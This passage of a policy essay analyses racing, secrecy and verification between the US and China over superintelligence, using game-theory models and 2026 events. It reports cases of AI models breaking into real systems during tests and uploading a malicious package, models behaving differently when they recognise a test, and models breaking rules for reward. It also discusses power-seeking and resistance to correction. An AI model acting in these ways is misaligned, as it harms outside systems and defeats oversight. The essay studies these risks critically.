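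Rendall and colleagues explain that control might fail because developers reward a model for behaving as they want but usually don't know why it does so. A model that has learned the wrong aims can behave perfectly in training and very differently afterwards. Even if it isn't hostile, it could be dangerous, because it might seek power and resist correction. Power and resources help with almost any aim, and an AI can't pursue its aims once it is switched off. Experts disagree about how likely this is. In the 2023 survey of AI experts, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

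### A race in which caution loses

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition affects safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

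A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to a team, where *e* is the team's enmity towards the others. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is large, capability affects who wins more than cutting corners does.

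Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. For example, two teams might have an enmity of 1 and capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, out of a maximum of 2.

Suppose first that everyone knows both capabilities. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 1.0. The other team can beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. This gives it nearly a 20% chance of success, and losing is worth nothing to it, so it takes the gamble. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3, the size of its lead. Its score is then 1.2, which the other team can't beat even with no precautions at all. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. In general, if the leader is ahead by Δ, its safety level is

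$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

up to a maximum of 1.

Now suppose that each team knows only its own capability, *x*. With *n* teams, the equilibrium is

$$s = \frac{x}{1 + e(n-1)}$$

again up to 1. In the example, each team's safety is half its capability. The stronger team chooses 0.75 and the weaker one 0.6, so the stronger team wins with a 25% chance of disaster. It is more careful than before because it expects to win anyway and can't see how close the other team is.

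If the teams don't even know their own capabilities, they all choose a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), which here is 1, or complete safety. Cutting safety by one percentage point would raise a team's chance of winning by half a point. But it would also add a one-point risk of disaster in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, so the team gains nothing.

The table gives the chance of disaster in this example, then the average over all the capabilities that two or five teams might have.

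| What the teams know | This example | Two teams, average | Five teams, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 25% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 70% | 42% | 67% |

### Why ignorance can be safer

This result supports secrecy. When two rivals know they are close, the leader has to take risks to stay in front. If they can't see each other's progress, they have less reason to take such risks. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might keep their knowledge secret when capability or enmity is high, although they warn that this could damage the trust needed for an agreement.

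Knowing a rival's capability can also make a race safer. If the two capabilities were 1.8 and 0.6, a leader that could see its rival's would know that it could be completely safe and still win. A leader that couldn't would choose a safety level of 0.9, leaving a 10% chance of disaster. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology, similarly finds that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects, one of which is that states compete less when they discover they are far apart.

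A state with a secret programme could test its rival's public models while hiding its own, so the two sides would not be equally ignorant. Armstrong and colleagues don't cover this case, but if their example is extended to it, the risk of disaster falls when the hidden team is ahead and rises when it is behind. Suppose the rival still chooses its safety as if neither side could see the other. A hidden team with a capability of 1.5 knows that a rival at 1.2 will choose 0.6 and score 0.6. It can therefore raise its own safety to almost 0.9 and still win, which cuts the chance of disaster from 25% to just over 10%. If the hidden team is the weaker one, it can win only by cutting its safety from 0.6 to just under 0.45, which raises the chance of disaster to just over 55%.

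Enmity matters at least as much as information. Halving it to 0.5 would cut the average risk for two teams that know each other's capabilities from 42% to about 23%. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed intolerable. Leaders who believe the sixth premise think this way. In the model, the more firmly both sides believe that losing would be as bad as a disaster, the less careful the winner is and the more likely a disaster becomes.

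### When rivals need to see each other slow down

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety once, so no team can slow down in response to a rival. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two companies change speed at any time, and their result is less favourable to secrecy. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

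In the model, two companies can each develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is below 1. Once the most advanced AI gets ahead of safety research, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. If that risk is low, both companies race. If it is intermediate, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both stable, and what each company does depends on what it expects of the other. If the risk is high enough, racing at full speed whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium.

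Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that nobody can see a company's new AI until some time after the company has built it. If *L* is the delay, a company that secretly goes back to full speed can gain a lead of

$$L(1-g)$$

before its rival notices. If safety research moves at half of full speed, a six-month delay lets the cheat get three months ahead, and a year's delay lets it get six months ahead. At intermediate levels of risk, mutual restraint therefore survives only if the delay is short enough. At high levels of risk, it can survive any delay, because both sides are sufficiently afraid of disaster.

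Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a race between companies that cannot restart once they stop. It finds that if each takes too long to notice that the other has stopped, both may keep going until disaster is certain. More transparency does not always help, because when the companies only partly trust each other, slightly faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

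The models reach different conclusions about secrecy because they concern different kinds of information. In the 2013 model, a team learns how strong its rival is and can use that knowledge only to decide how much risk to take. In the 2026 models, a company can also learn whether its rival has slowed down, which may persuade it to slow down too. A secret programme hides both kinds of information, which might make two states a little more careful if they are certain to race to the end, but makes it harder for states that would stop if their rival did to find out whether it has.

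### The AI that would be worst to lose

Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI able to give its owner a decisive advantage is also the worst AI to lose control of. It would have to be able to overpower a great power's armed forces, and its owner's would be no safer. It would probably also have to act on its own to be so useful in war.

Racing can still be rational for a state that cares mainly about its own survival. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which would lead either to a loss of control or to Chinese domination. If American leaders think those outcomes are equally bad, they should go ahead. But they should hold back if haste raised their own risk of losing control above 20%, or if an agreement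 with China cut the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%. The example treats human extinction as no worse than defeat, which most people outside the government would probably reject.

Katzke and Futerman expect haste to greatly increase the risk of losing control of AI. To be decisive, an AI would have to outclass every rival AI as well as existing weapons. They think this would probably require extremely fast progress, perhaps with AI doing AI research in place of humans. Methods for controlling one model might not work on a far more capable model, and researchers would have very little time to develop new methods.

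A decisive lead may not require such speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state is three months ahead and needs to be 24 months ahead, measured at today's pace of research. If AI made its research ten times faster while its rival's pace stayed the same, it would reach that lead in about ten weeks. If it instead kept to today's pace and halved its rival's, for example through export controls or sabotage, it would take three and a half years, leaving much more time for safety work.

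Katzke and Futerman think the slow route is less likely to work, because rivals would see it coming and have time to spy or attack, and because gradual advances tend to spread across borders. The threat of attack may be weaker than they suggest, since both countries have nuclear weapons. Theft is a bigger problem, because a rival with three and a half years to steal the model would probably succeed. A country could therefore build a decisive lead slowly, but would find it hard to keep. People who expect a lead of a few months to be decisive are nearly always assuming the fast route.

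Fast progress would also be less dangerous if AI sped up safety research just as much. In Fudenberg and Koh's later model, the risk depends on how far AI gets ahead of safety research, and faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. AI might do much of that research, but somebody would have to decide whether to trust its results. A government that left that decision to the AI would be relying on the system it was trying to check.

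### Models that broke into real systems

No superintelligence exists to test, but in 2026 there was evidence that companies could not fully control their existing models. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

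In its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged this behaviour misaligned but found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

In these incidents, a mistake by staff gave the models internet access, and the models then failed to stop when there were signs that something was wrong. Because the tests asked the models to hack, the incidents are weak evidence that AI will seek power for itself. They are better evidence that an AI can do serious damage while trying to follow its instructions. Anthropic was investigating its own models, which may have biased its findings, although its conclusion was unfavourable.

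Rendall and colleagues cite reports on other incidents as evidence that AIs knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. OpenAI and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, both reported on one of these, a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues add that frontier models can often recognise a test and sometimes change their behaviour when they do. Good behaviour in a test is therefore only limited evidence of how a model will behave in use. In Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, the models mistook the real world for a test.

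None of these models was powerful enough to overthrow a government, and the companies were able to write reports about them afterwards. Developers can learn from failures like these and fix the cause before building something more dangerous, but a race would leave them less time to do this.

### Whether a lead buys time for safety

The best reply to these worries is that a state with a large lead can slow down without being overtaken. Rendall and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's claim that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right. American developers could stop for a month to investigate a strange result and still be ahead if China were two years behind, but not if it were only a week behind.

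Fudenberg and Koh's later model shows how large the lead would have to be. Suppose the leader's AI is *D* months ahead of what safety research can handle, and its rival is *G* months behind. If the leader pauses while the rival continues at full speed, the rival catches up after *G* months. Safety research catches up after *D*/*g* months. The leader can therefore make its AI safe before it loses its lead if

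$$G \ge \frac{D}{g}$$

If the leader needs two months of full-speed safety research to learn to control its AI, but the research moves at half speed, it has to pause for four months. A three-month lead would run out a month before the pause ended, while a one-year lead would leave eight months to spare. The pause would still carry some risk, because the leader would have an AI it didn't know how to control. The leader would also have to be sure that its lead was real and that nobody had stolen the model.

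Some experimental evidence suggests that people in the lead are more careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a game in pairs. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices increased the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. Players who were ahead tended to choose the unsafe option less often, while those who fell behind chose it more. Players were also more likely to choose it after their opponent had.

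However, the effect of being ahead was fragile. It was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another, and Fernández Domingos and Han looked for it only after the data had failed to support their original hypotheses. The setbacks affected only the player who took the risk, whereas losing control of a superintelligence could harm everyone. The finding that players copied each other's unsafe choices was stronger, and it is less encouraging for anyone who wants to win a race safely.

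A leader far enough ahead to pause might still choose not to. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.340 to the leader if the rival never slows, while continuing to race is worth 0.345. This small difference is enough to keep the leader racing. If the leader expects the rival to slow down too after catching up, pausing becomes worthwhile. A lead is therefore more likely to improve safety when each side expects some restraint from the other, but people who want a secret programme usually assume that the rival will show none.

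A large gap in safety research can also discourage a pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader never stops when safety research is far behind, because it would lose too much by waiting for the research to catch up. The leader is therefore least willing to give up some of its lead when its AI is most dangerous. A government might be more cautious than a company, since it would care about deaths as well as profits. But it might also value the lead more, because it feared being conquered.

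Racing can also use up the resources a pause would need. *Against racing to AGI* points out that competition encourages developers to move researchers and AI labour from safety to making models more capable. Much safety research also measures how dangerous models are, which helps only if someone is willing to hold back when a model proves dangerous.

Aschenbrenner's plan also assumes that the government would be willing to give up some of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt this, because the Trump administration has promised "global AI dominance" but shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right aims. A later government might care more, but a lead that took years to build could easily pass to officials who had never agreed to give any of it up.

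### One project instead of several

A government could also reduce racing by merging its own country's developers. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from five teams to two cuts the average risk from 67% to 42% when all teams know each other's capabilities and enmity is 1. A team with no rivals would have no reason to hurry. Similarly, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry's fixed resources among more developers shifts them towards speed.

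Unless China joined the merger, though, the single American project would still have a rival, and it might be more hostile to that rival than the companies had been to one another. OpenAI's managers would presumably rather see Anthropic succeed than see AI cause a catastrophe, but a government that thought Chinese superintelligence would mean permanent subjugation might consider it almost as bad as a catastrophe. In the model, the average risk would be about 45% with five companies and an enmity of 0.5, and 42% with two state projects and an enmity of 1, so nearly all the benefit of having fewer teams would disappear.

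Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a US national project with leaving AI to lightly regulated companies. They credit the national project with being able to impose safeguards centrally and with keeping dangerous AI from spreading, but still rate its risk of losing control as "high", the same as for the companies. These ratings are their judgements, and they work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which already regards loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon. Someone less pessimistic could reasonably think that central safeguards would help more.

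Those safeguards would depend on a few people being willing to use them, since a secret programme would have few outsiders to correct it. Barnett and Scher list, among the questions that still need research, how a national project could recognise that its strategy had become too dangerous. A government would need an answer before starting the project, because officials who had spent years and many billions of dollars on winning would find it hard to decide fairly whether to stop.

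## Whether restraint can hold between rivals

A government that decided not to race would still have to worry about what its rival was doing. Restraint has a good chance of holding if the rival is racing only because it fears losing, but little chance if the rival is determined to win.

Game theorists distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. A promise to hold back is unreliable because each side would gain by breaking it. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. A promise can then hold if both sides believe it.

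Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. Mutual restraint is worth much more to a state than winning, because a state that raced alone might still provoke an attack, lose control of its AI, or see a few of its own officials use the AI to seize power. The table illustrates this with their invented payoffs for one state, where higher numbers are better. The rival's payoffs are symmetric.

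| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the state thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. The state should hold back if

$$10p > 1 + p, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{9}$$

In Katzke and Futerman's model, even a state that was 80% sure its rival would race should hold back, because its average payoff would be 2 rather than the 1.2 it would get from racing. They conclude that even inspections that were far from perfect could make restraint worthwhile, but that conclusion depends on the payoffs they chose.

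### What winning and losing are worth

Let *W* be the payoff for racing alone, which Katzke and Futerman set at 2. If the other payoffs stay the same, the state should hold back only if

$$p > \frac{1}{11 - W}$$

The threshold is 17% if *W* is 5, 33% if it is 8, and 50% if it is 9. If *W* is above 10, the state should race whatever its rival does. If the rival has the same payoffs, the game is then a prisoner's dilemma.

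Some people talk as if *W* were that high. Katzke and Futerman quote Aschenbrenner's claim that states with superintelligence will have "complete dominance" over those without it. President Trump says that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei repeated the line approvingly in September 2026 but added that the technology had very real risks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

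Dominance pushes *W* above 10 only if the winner is also likely enough to keep control of the AI and of the officials who run it. Suppose victory is worth 20, twice as much as mutual restraint, if the winner keeps control, and nothing otherwise. If the chance of keeping control is 40%, *W* is 8 and restraint can hold. At 60%, *W* is 12 and the state should race. Two officials could therefore agree about how powerful superintelligence would be and still disagree about racing, because one is more confident that the engineers can control it.

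Many supporters of a race care less about dominating China than about stopping China from dominating them, so the payoff for being left behind matters more to them than the payoff for winning. Katzke and Futerman set the payoff for being left behind at 0, only one point worse than a race, because they think a race would be nearly as disastrous as defeat. If that payoff were −7, a state should hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same.

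A state that expects to be no worse off after losing than in a race should hold back even if there is only a tiny chance that its rival will too. Reassuring a rival about how it would be treated if it lost can therefore encourage restraint as much as inspections can. A secret programme makes restraint less likely once the rival suspects it, because the rival then has less reason to expect the other side to hold back and more reason to fear defeat.

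### How well an agreement would have to work

In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees a 10% risk in building superintelligence and a 20% risk that China will build it if the United States does not. As a rough standard, an agreement would have to bring the second risk below 10%, which means preventing more than half of the cases in which China would otherwise have succeeded.

Catching a violation is not enough, because somebody also has to stop it. If *d* is the chance of detecting a violation and *m* is the chance that the response works, the remaining risk is

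$$20\% \times (1 - dm)$$

If inspectors caught 80% of violations and the response worked 60% of the time, the remaining risk would be 10.4%, slightly too high for the United States to accept the agreement. If the response worked 70% of the time, the risk would be 8.8%, and the United States should accept. Fear of getting caught might also deter China, which would reduce the risk further.

The share of violations an agreement must prevent depends on how dangerous American leaders think their own project is. If they put the chance of losing control at 5%, it would have to prevent more than three-quarters of them. Leaders who thought the risk was lower would need stricter inspections.

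The standard also changes if human extinction is worse than defeat. Suppose a Chinese superintelligence would have the same 10% chance of escaping control, and that loss of control means extinction. If the United States holds back, it faces a 2% chance of extinction and an 18% chance of defeat. If it builds a superintelligence, it faces a 10% chance of extinction. It should hold back, even without an agreement, if extinction is more than 2.25 times as bad as defeat.

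### Halting AI or capping it

Barnett and Scher favour an international halt to frontier AI development until researchers have good reason to think they can continue safely. They think the halt could last decades. Governments would first build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop AI development if they chose to.

Barnett and Scher rate the risks of war and losing control as low under a halt and high under a US national project. They see a medium risk that the world would get stuck with harmful values or institutions under a halt. They also acknowledge that a halt would be hard to implement, would delay AI's benefits, and would not be a complete strategy.

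A government that doubted AI was very dangerous might still want the off switch as insurance. But rivals would have to let each other monitor their chips before they had agreed to stop anything, and that already requires some trust.

Governments could instead limit how much computing power a developer may use to train one model. Scher and Thiergart describe a possible scheme in which inspectors would find the AI chips, exclude sites too small to break the limit, and check what the remaining chips were doing. Each site would keep a register of its work, and inspectors could rerun samples of that work in a data centre that both sides trusted.

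They could also restrict the connections between chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, since sending text takes little data, but they could not contribute efficiently to a huge training run, in which chips have to exchange far more.

A cap on computing power would cost companies less than a halt, because they could keep selling models and running smaller experiments. But governments would have to keep lowering the cap, because better methods would let developers build more capable models with the same compute. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, then after three years a developer at the cap could match what would have taken 27 times as much compute at the start. Scher and Thiergart add that governments might have to regulate how developers improve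 a model after its main training run, and how much computing power the model uses to answer questions.

### Promises and precautions

Rivals could also keep developing AI but promise not to use it to dominate each other. Barnett and Scher suggest that credible promises of non-aggression, or a plan to share AI's benefits, might help states move from threatening sabotage to a verified agreement. Such promises would be easy to make and would address the fear of being left behind.

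Katzke and Futerman doubt that a promise can bind a state that thinks its survival is at stake. A state that breaks its word loses credibility, but that would hardly matter if it had just gained power over everyone else. Inspectors can count a state's chips but can't verify what it intends. Sharing benefits early would be more convincing, since the rival would already have something to lose if the arrangement collapsed.

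A government could also decide against a crash programme without waiting for its rival to do the same. To protect itself in case the rival raced, it would test AI companies' models, get early access to them, secure their weights against theft, and strengthen its own networks against attack.

Under a new US national security memorandum, the military and intelligence agencies must quickly adopt advanced models from several suppliers so that they do not depend on any one company, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. Wiblin wants Congress to fund the government's AI testing centre properly and make companies fix their security before they train more powerful models. He also wants stronger chip export controls, partly because they would help the United States negotiate a treaty. Scher and Thiergart think strong export controls and security could make a treaty unnecessary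 for a while, because the US government could then control frontier AI through domestic rules.

These precautions make restraint less risky, because a country with secure networks and a good understanding of the latest models has less to fear from falling a few months behind. They would be worth having even if a rival never raced. But they would not stop a rival from building a superintelligence and losing control of it, and they might be useless against an AI that improved very quickly.

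Some precautions also look aggressive to a rival. China has little reason to mind if American hospitals fix their software, but chip controls slow its AI industry. A government that wants to protect itself while reassuring its rival should therefore start with testing and defence.

### Cheating

A rival could sign an agreement and secretly keep building. Satellites and chip records would reveal only some violations. Baker and colleagues propose six main ways to check large AI projects. Three use technology: security features built into chips, devices that monitor the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three use people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies.

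Suppose each method has an independent 30% chance of catching a violation. The three that use people would together have a 66% chance, and all six would have an 88% chance. To meet the standard in Katzke and Futerman's example, the response to a violation would have to work more than 76% of the time with those three methods, or about 57% of the time with all six.

Methods that rely on people, such as whistleblowing and interviews, need little preparation. But Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get round the technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them. The methods may also be less independent than this calculation assumes, since a government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews.

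Inspections can also reveal too much. Inspectors have to see enough to know that a state is complying, but not so much that they learn how to defeat it. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this problem is the main reason arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about arms control for superintelligence because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from ordinary AI work and to be separate from the rest of the economy.

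That was more convincing when they wrote it in December 2024. By 2026, the leading companies were using their commercial models to help build the next ones. The same data centre could serve customers one day and help build superintelligence the next, so inspectors would need to know what its chips were doing. Baker and colleagues hope devices could check this without revealing the models, but many of the necessary technologies do not exist yet.

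### Enforcement and outsiders

If inspectors catch a violation, somebody has to respond. Katzke and Futerman quote the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke a moratorium. They think the prospect of a new race, and of the conflict it could cause, would usually be enough to deter cheating, since a side that doesn't want a race shouldn't want to start one.

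Threatening to restart deters cheating only if the honest side can catch up. If AI has made research ten times faster and one side cheats unnoticed for three months while the other has stopped, the cheater makes progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. The other side might never catch up. The threat is therefore weaker once AI has automated AI research, which is a good reason to reach an agreement before then or to limit automated research in particular. Sabotage is another possible response to cheating, but it could start a war.

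It is also unclear how a government should respond to ambiguous evidence. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors face this problem when a state refuses to cooperate, but that other states can treat the refusal itself as a sign of guilt. An AI agreement could likewise make it a violation to turn inspectors away.

Even if the United States and China both complied, another country might build what they had given up. Few could do so soon, because most governments could not afford it and any newcomer would have to buy chips from the same few suppliers. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls help by concentrating chips in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments that have to take part.

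This protection would not last for decades. As developers learned to train powerful models with fewer chips, more countries and eventually private groups could build them. An agreement between two governments might be enough for a pause of a few years, but a long halt would need almost every country with AI chips to join.

### The companies' calls to slow down

In July 2026, AI company employees asked the US government to support international control over the pace of automated AI research, but they did not call for an immediate pause. In their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they warned that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. The employees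 were describing a trust dilemma, in which they would prefer to slow down if their rivals did too.

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to slow the improvement of their models. In 2023, Amodei had thought this made little sense, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. But AI had since begun to speed up its own development, and Amodei was alarmed by the hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Amodei argued that another year or two to work on safety could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

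Amodei proposed that independent evaluators should work inside each company, with access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on standards and limits, some of which would need government support because of legal obstacles. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, and Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Such evaluators could give each company better evidence that its competitors were keeping their word.

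Amodei did not want to rely on trusting China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to protect American models from copying. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws that would include speed limits on AI improving itself. Amodei still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not "build AI first".

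Critics doubted that the companies should be in charge of slowing down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position might benefit from a slowdown that kept its competitors behind. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Anthropic was encouraging others to race by racing to superintelligence itself.

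Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of restraint than essays. On 28 September, OpenAI said it was holding back its Astra 6.1 model because the model had failed to meet safety standards in internal tests, Hürriyet Daily News reported. That was a sacrifice, but a company can delay a release without slowing its research. In November, OpenAI published data on how well its models predicted text in training and proposed using the data to measure the pace of progress, according to Mowshowitz. If its competitors published the same data, each company could judge whether the others were slowing down, provided none of them falsified it.

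### An accord without enforcement

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring worked, hire an independent auditor, and set up a board committee to make sure any problems were fixed.

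None of these measures limits how fast a company can develop AI. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties or means of enforcement and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord could still help later, because an agreement to slow down would need auditors who already understood the companies' work.

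Trump rejected the companies' call for a slowdown and opposes binding rules on AI. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Wiblin thinks winning those votes, or changing Trump's mind, would probably take another AI incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face hack.

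Some politicians and campaigners want to go much further than the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and the group Irreplaceable has started a campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier AI development, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In a September poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, but they might not support a halt if they thought China would carry on.

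### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche on why this could be useful. If American AI agents accidentally got into Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how the United States could convince China that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. The channel's value will depend on what counts as an incident and who responds when one is reported.

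The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The promise concerned how they would use AI, and they announced no way to check it. Bessent also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Before the meeting, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times.

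China had already reacted angrily to the American companies' calls for a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. This response was predictable, because the plan would slow everyone down while continuing to deny China the best chips.

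It also reveals a weakness in Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, which give both states 10 for mutual restraint. If restraint kept China permanently behind, it might be worth only 4 to China. With the other payoffs unchanged, China should then hold back only if it thought the chance of American restraint was above one in three, rather than one in nine. The United States could make restraint worth more to China by selling it chips under an agreement that let inspectors check how it used them. Baker and colleagues suggest that such checks could replace some blanket export bans, which would also give American companies more customers.
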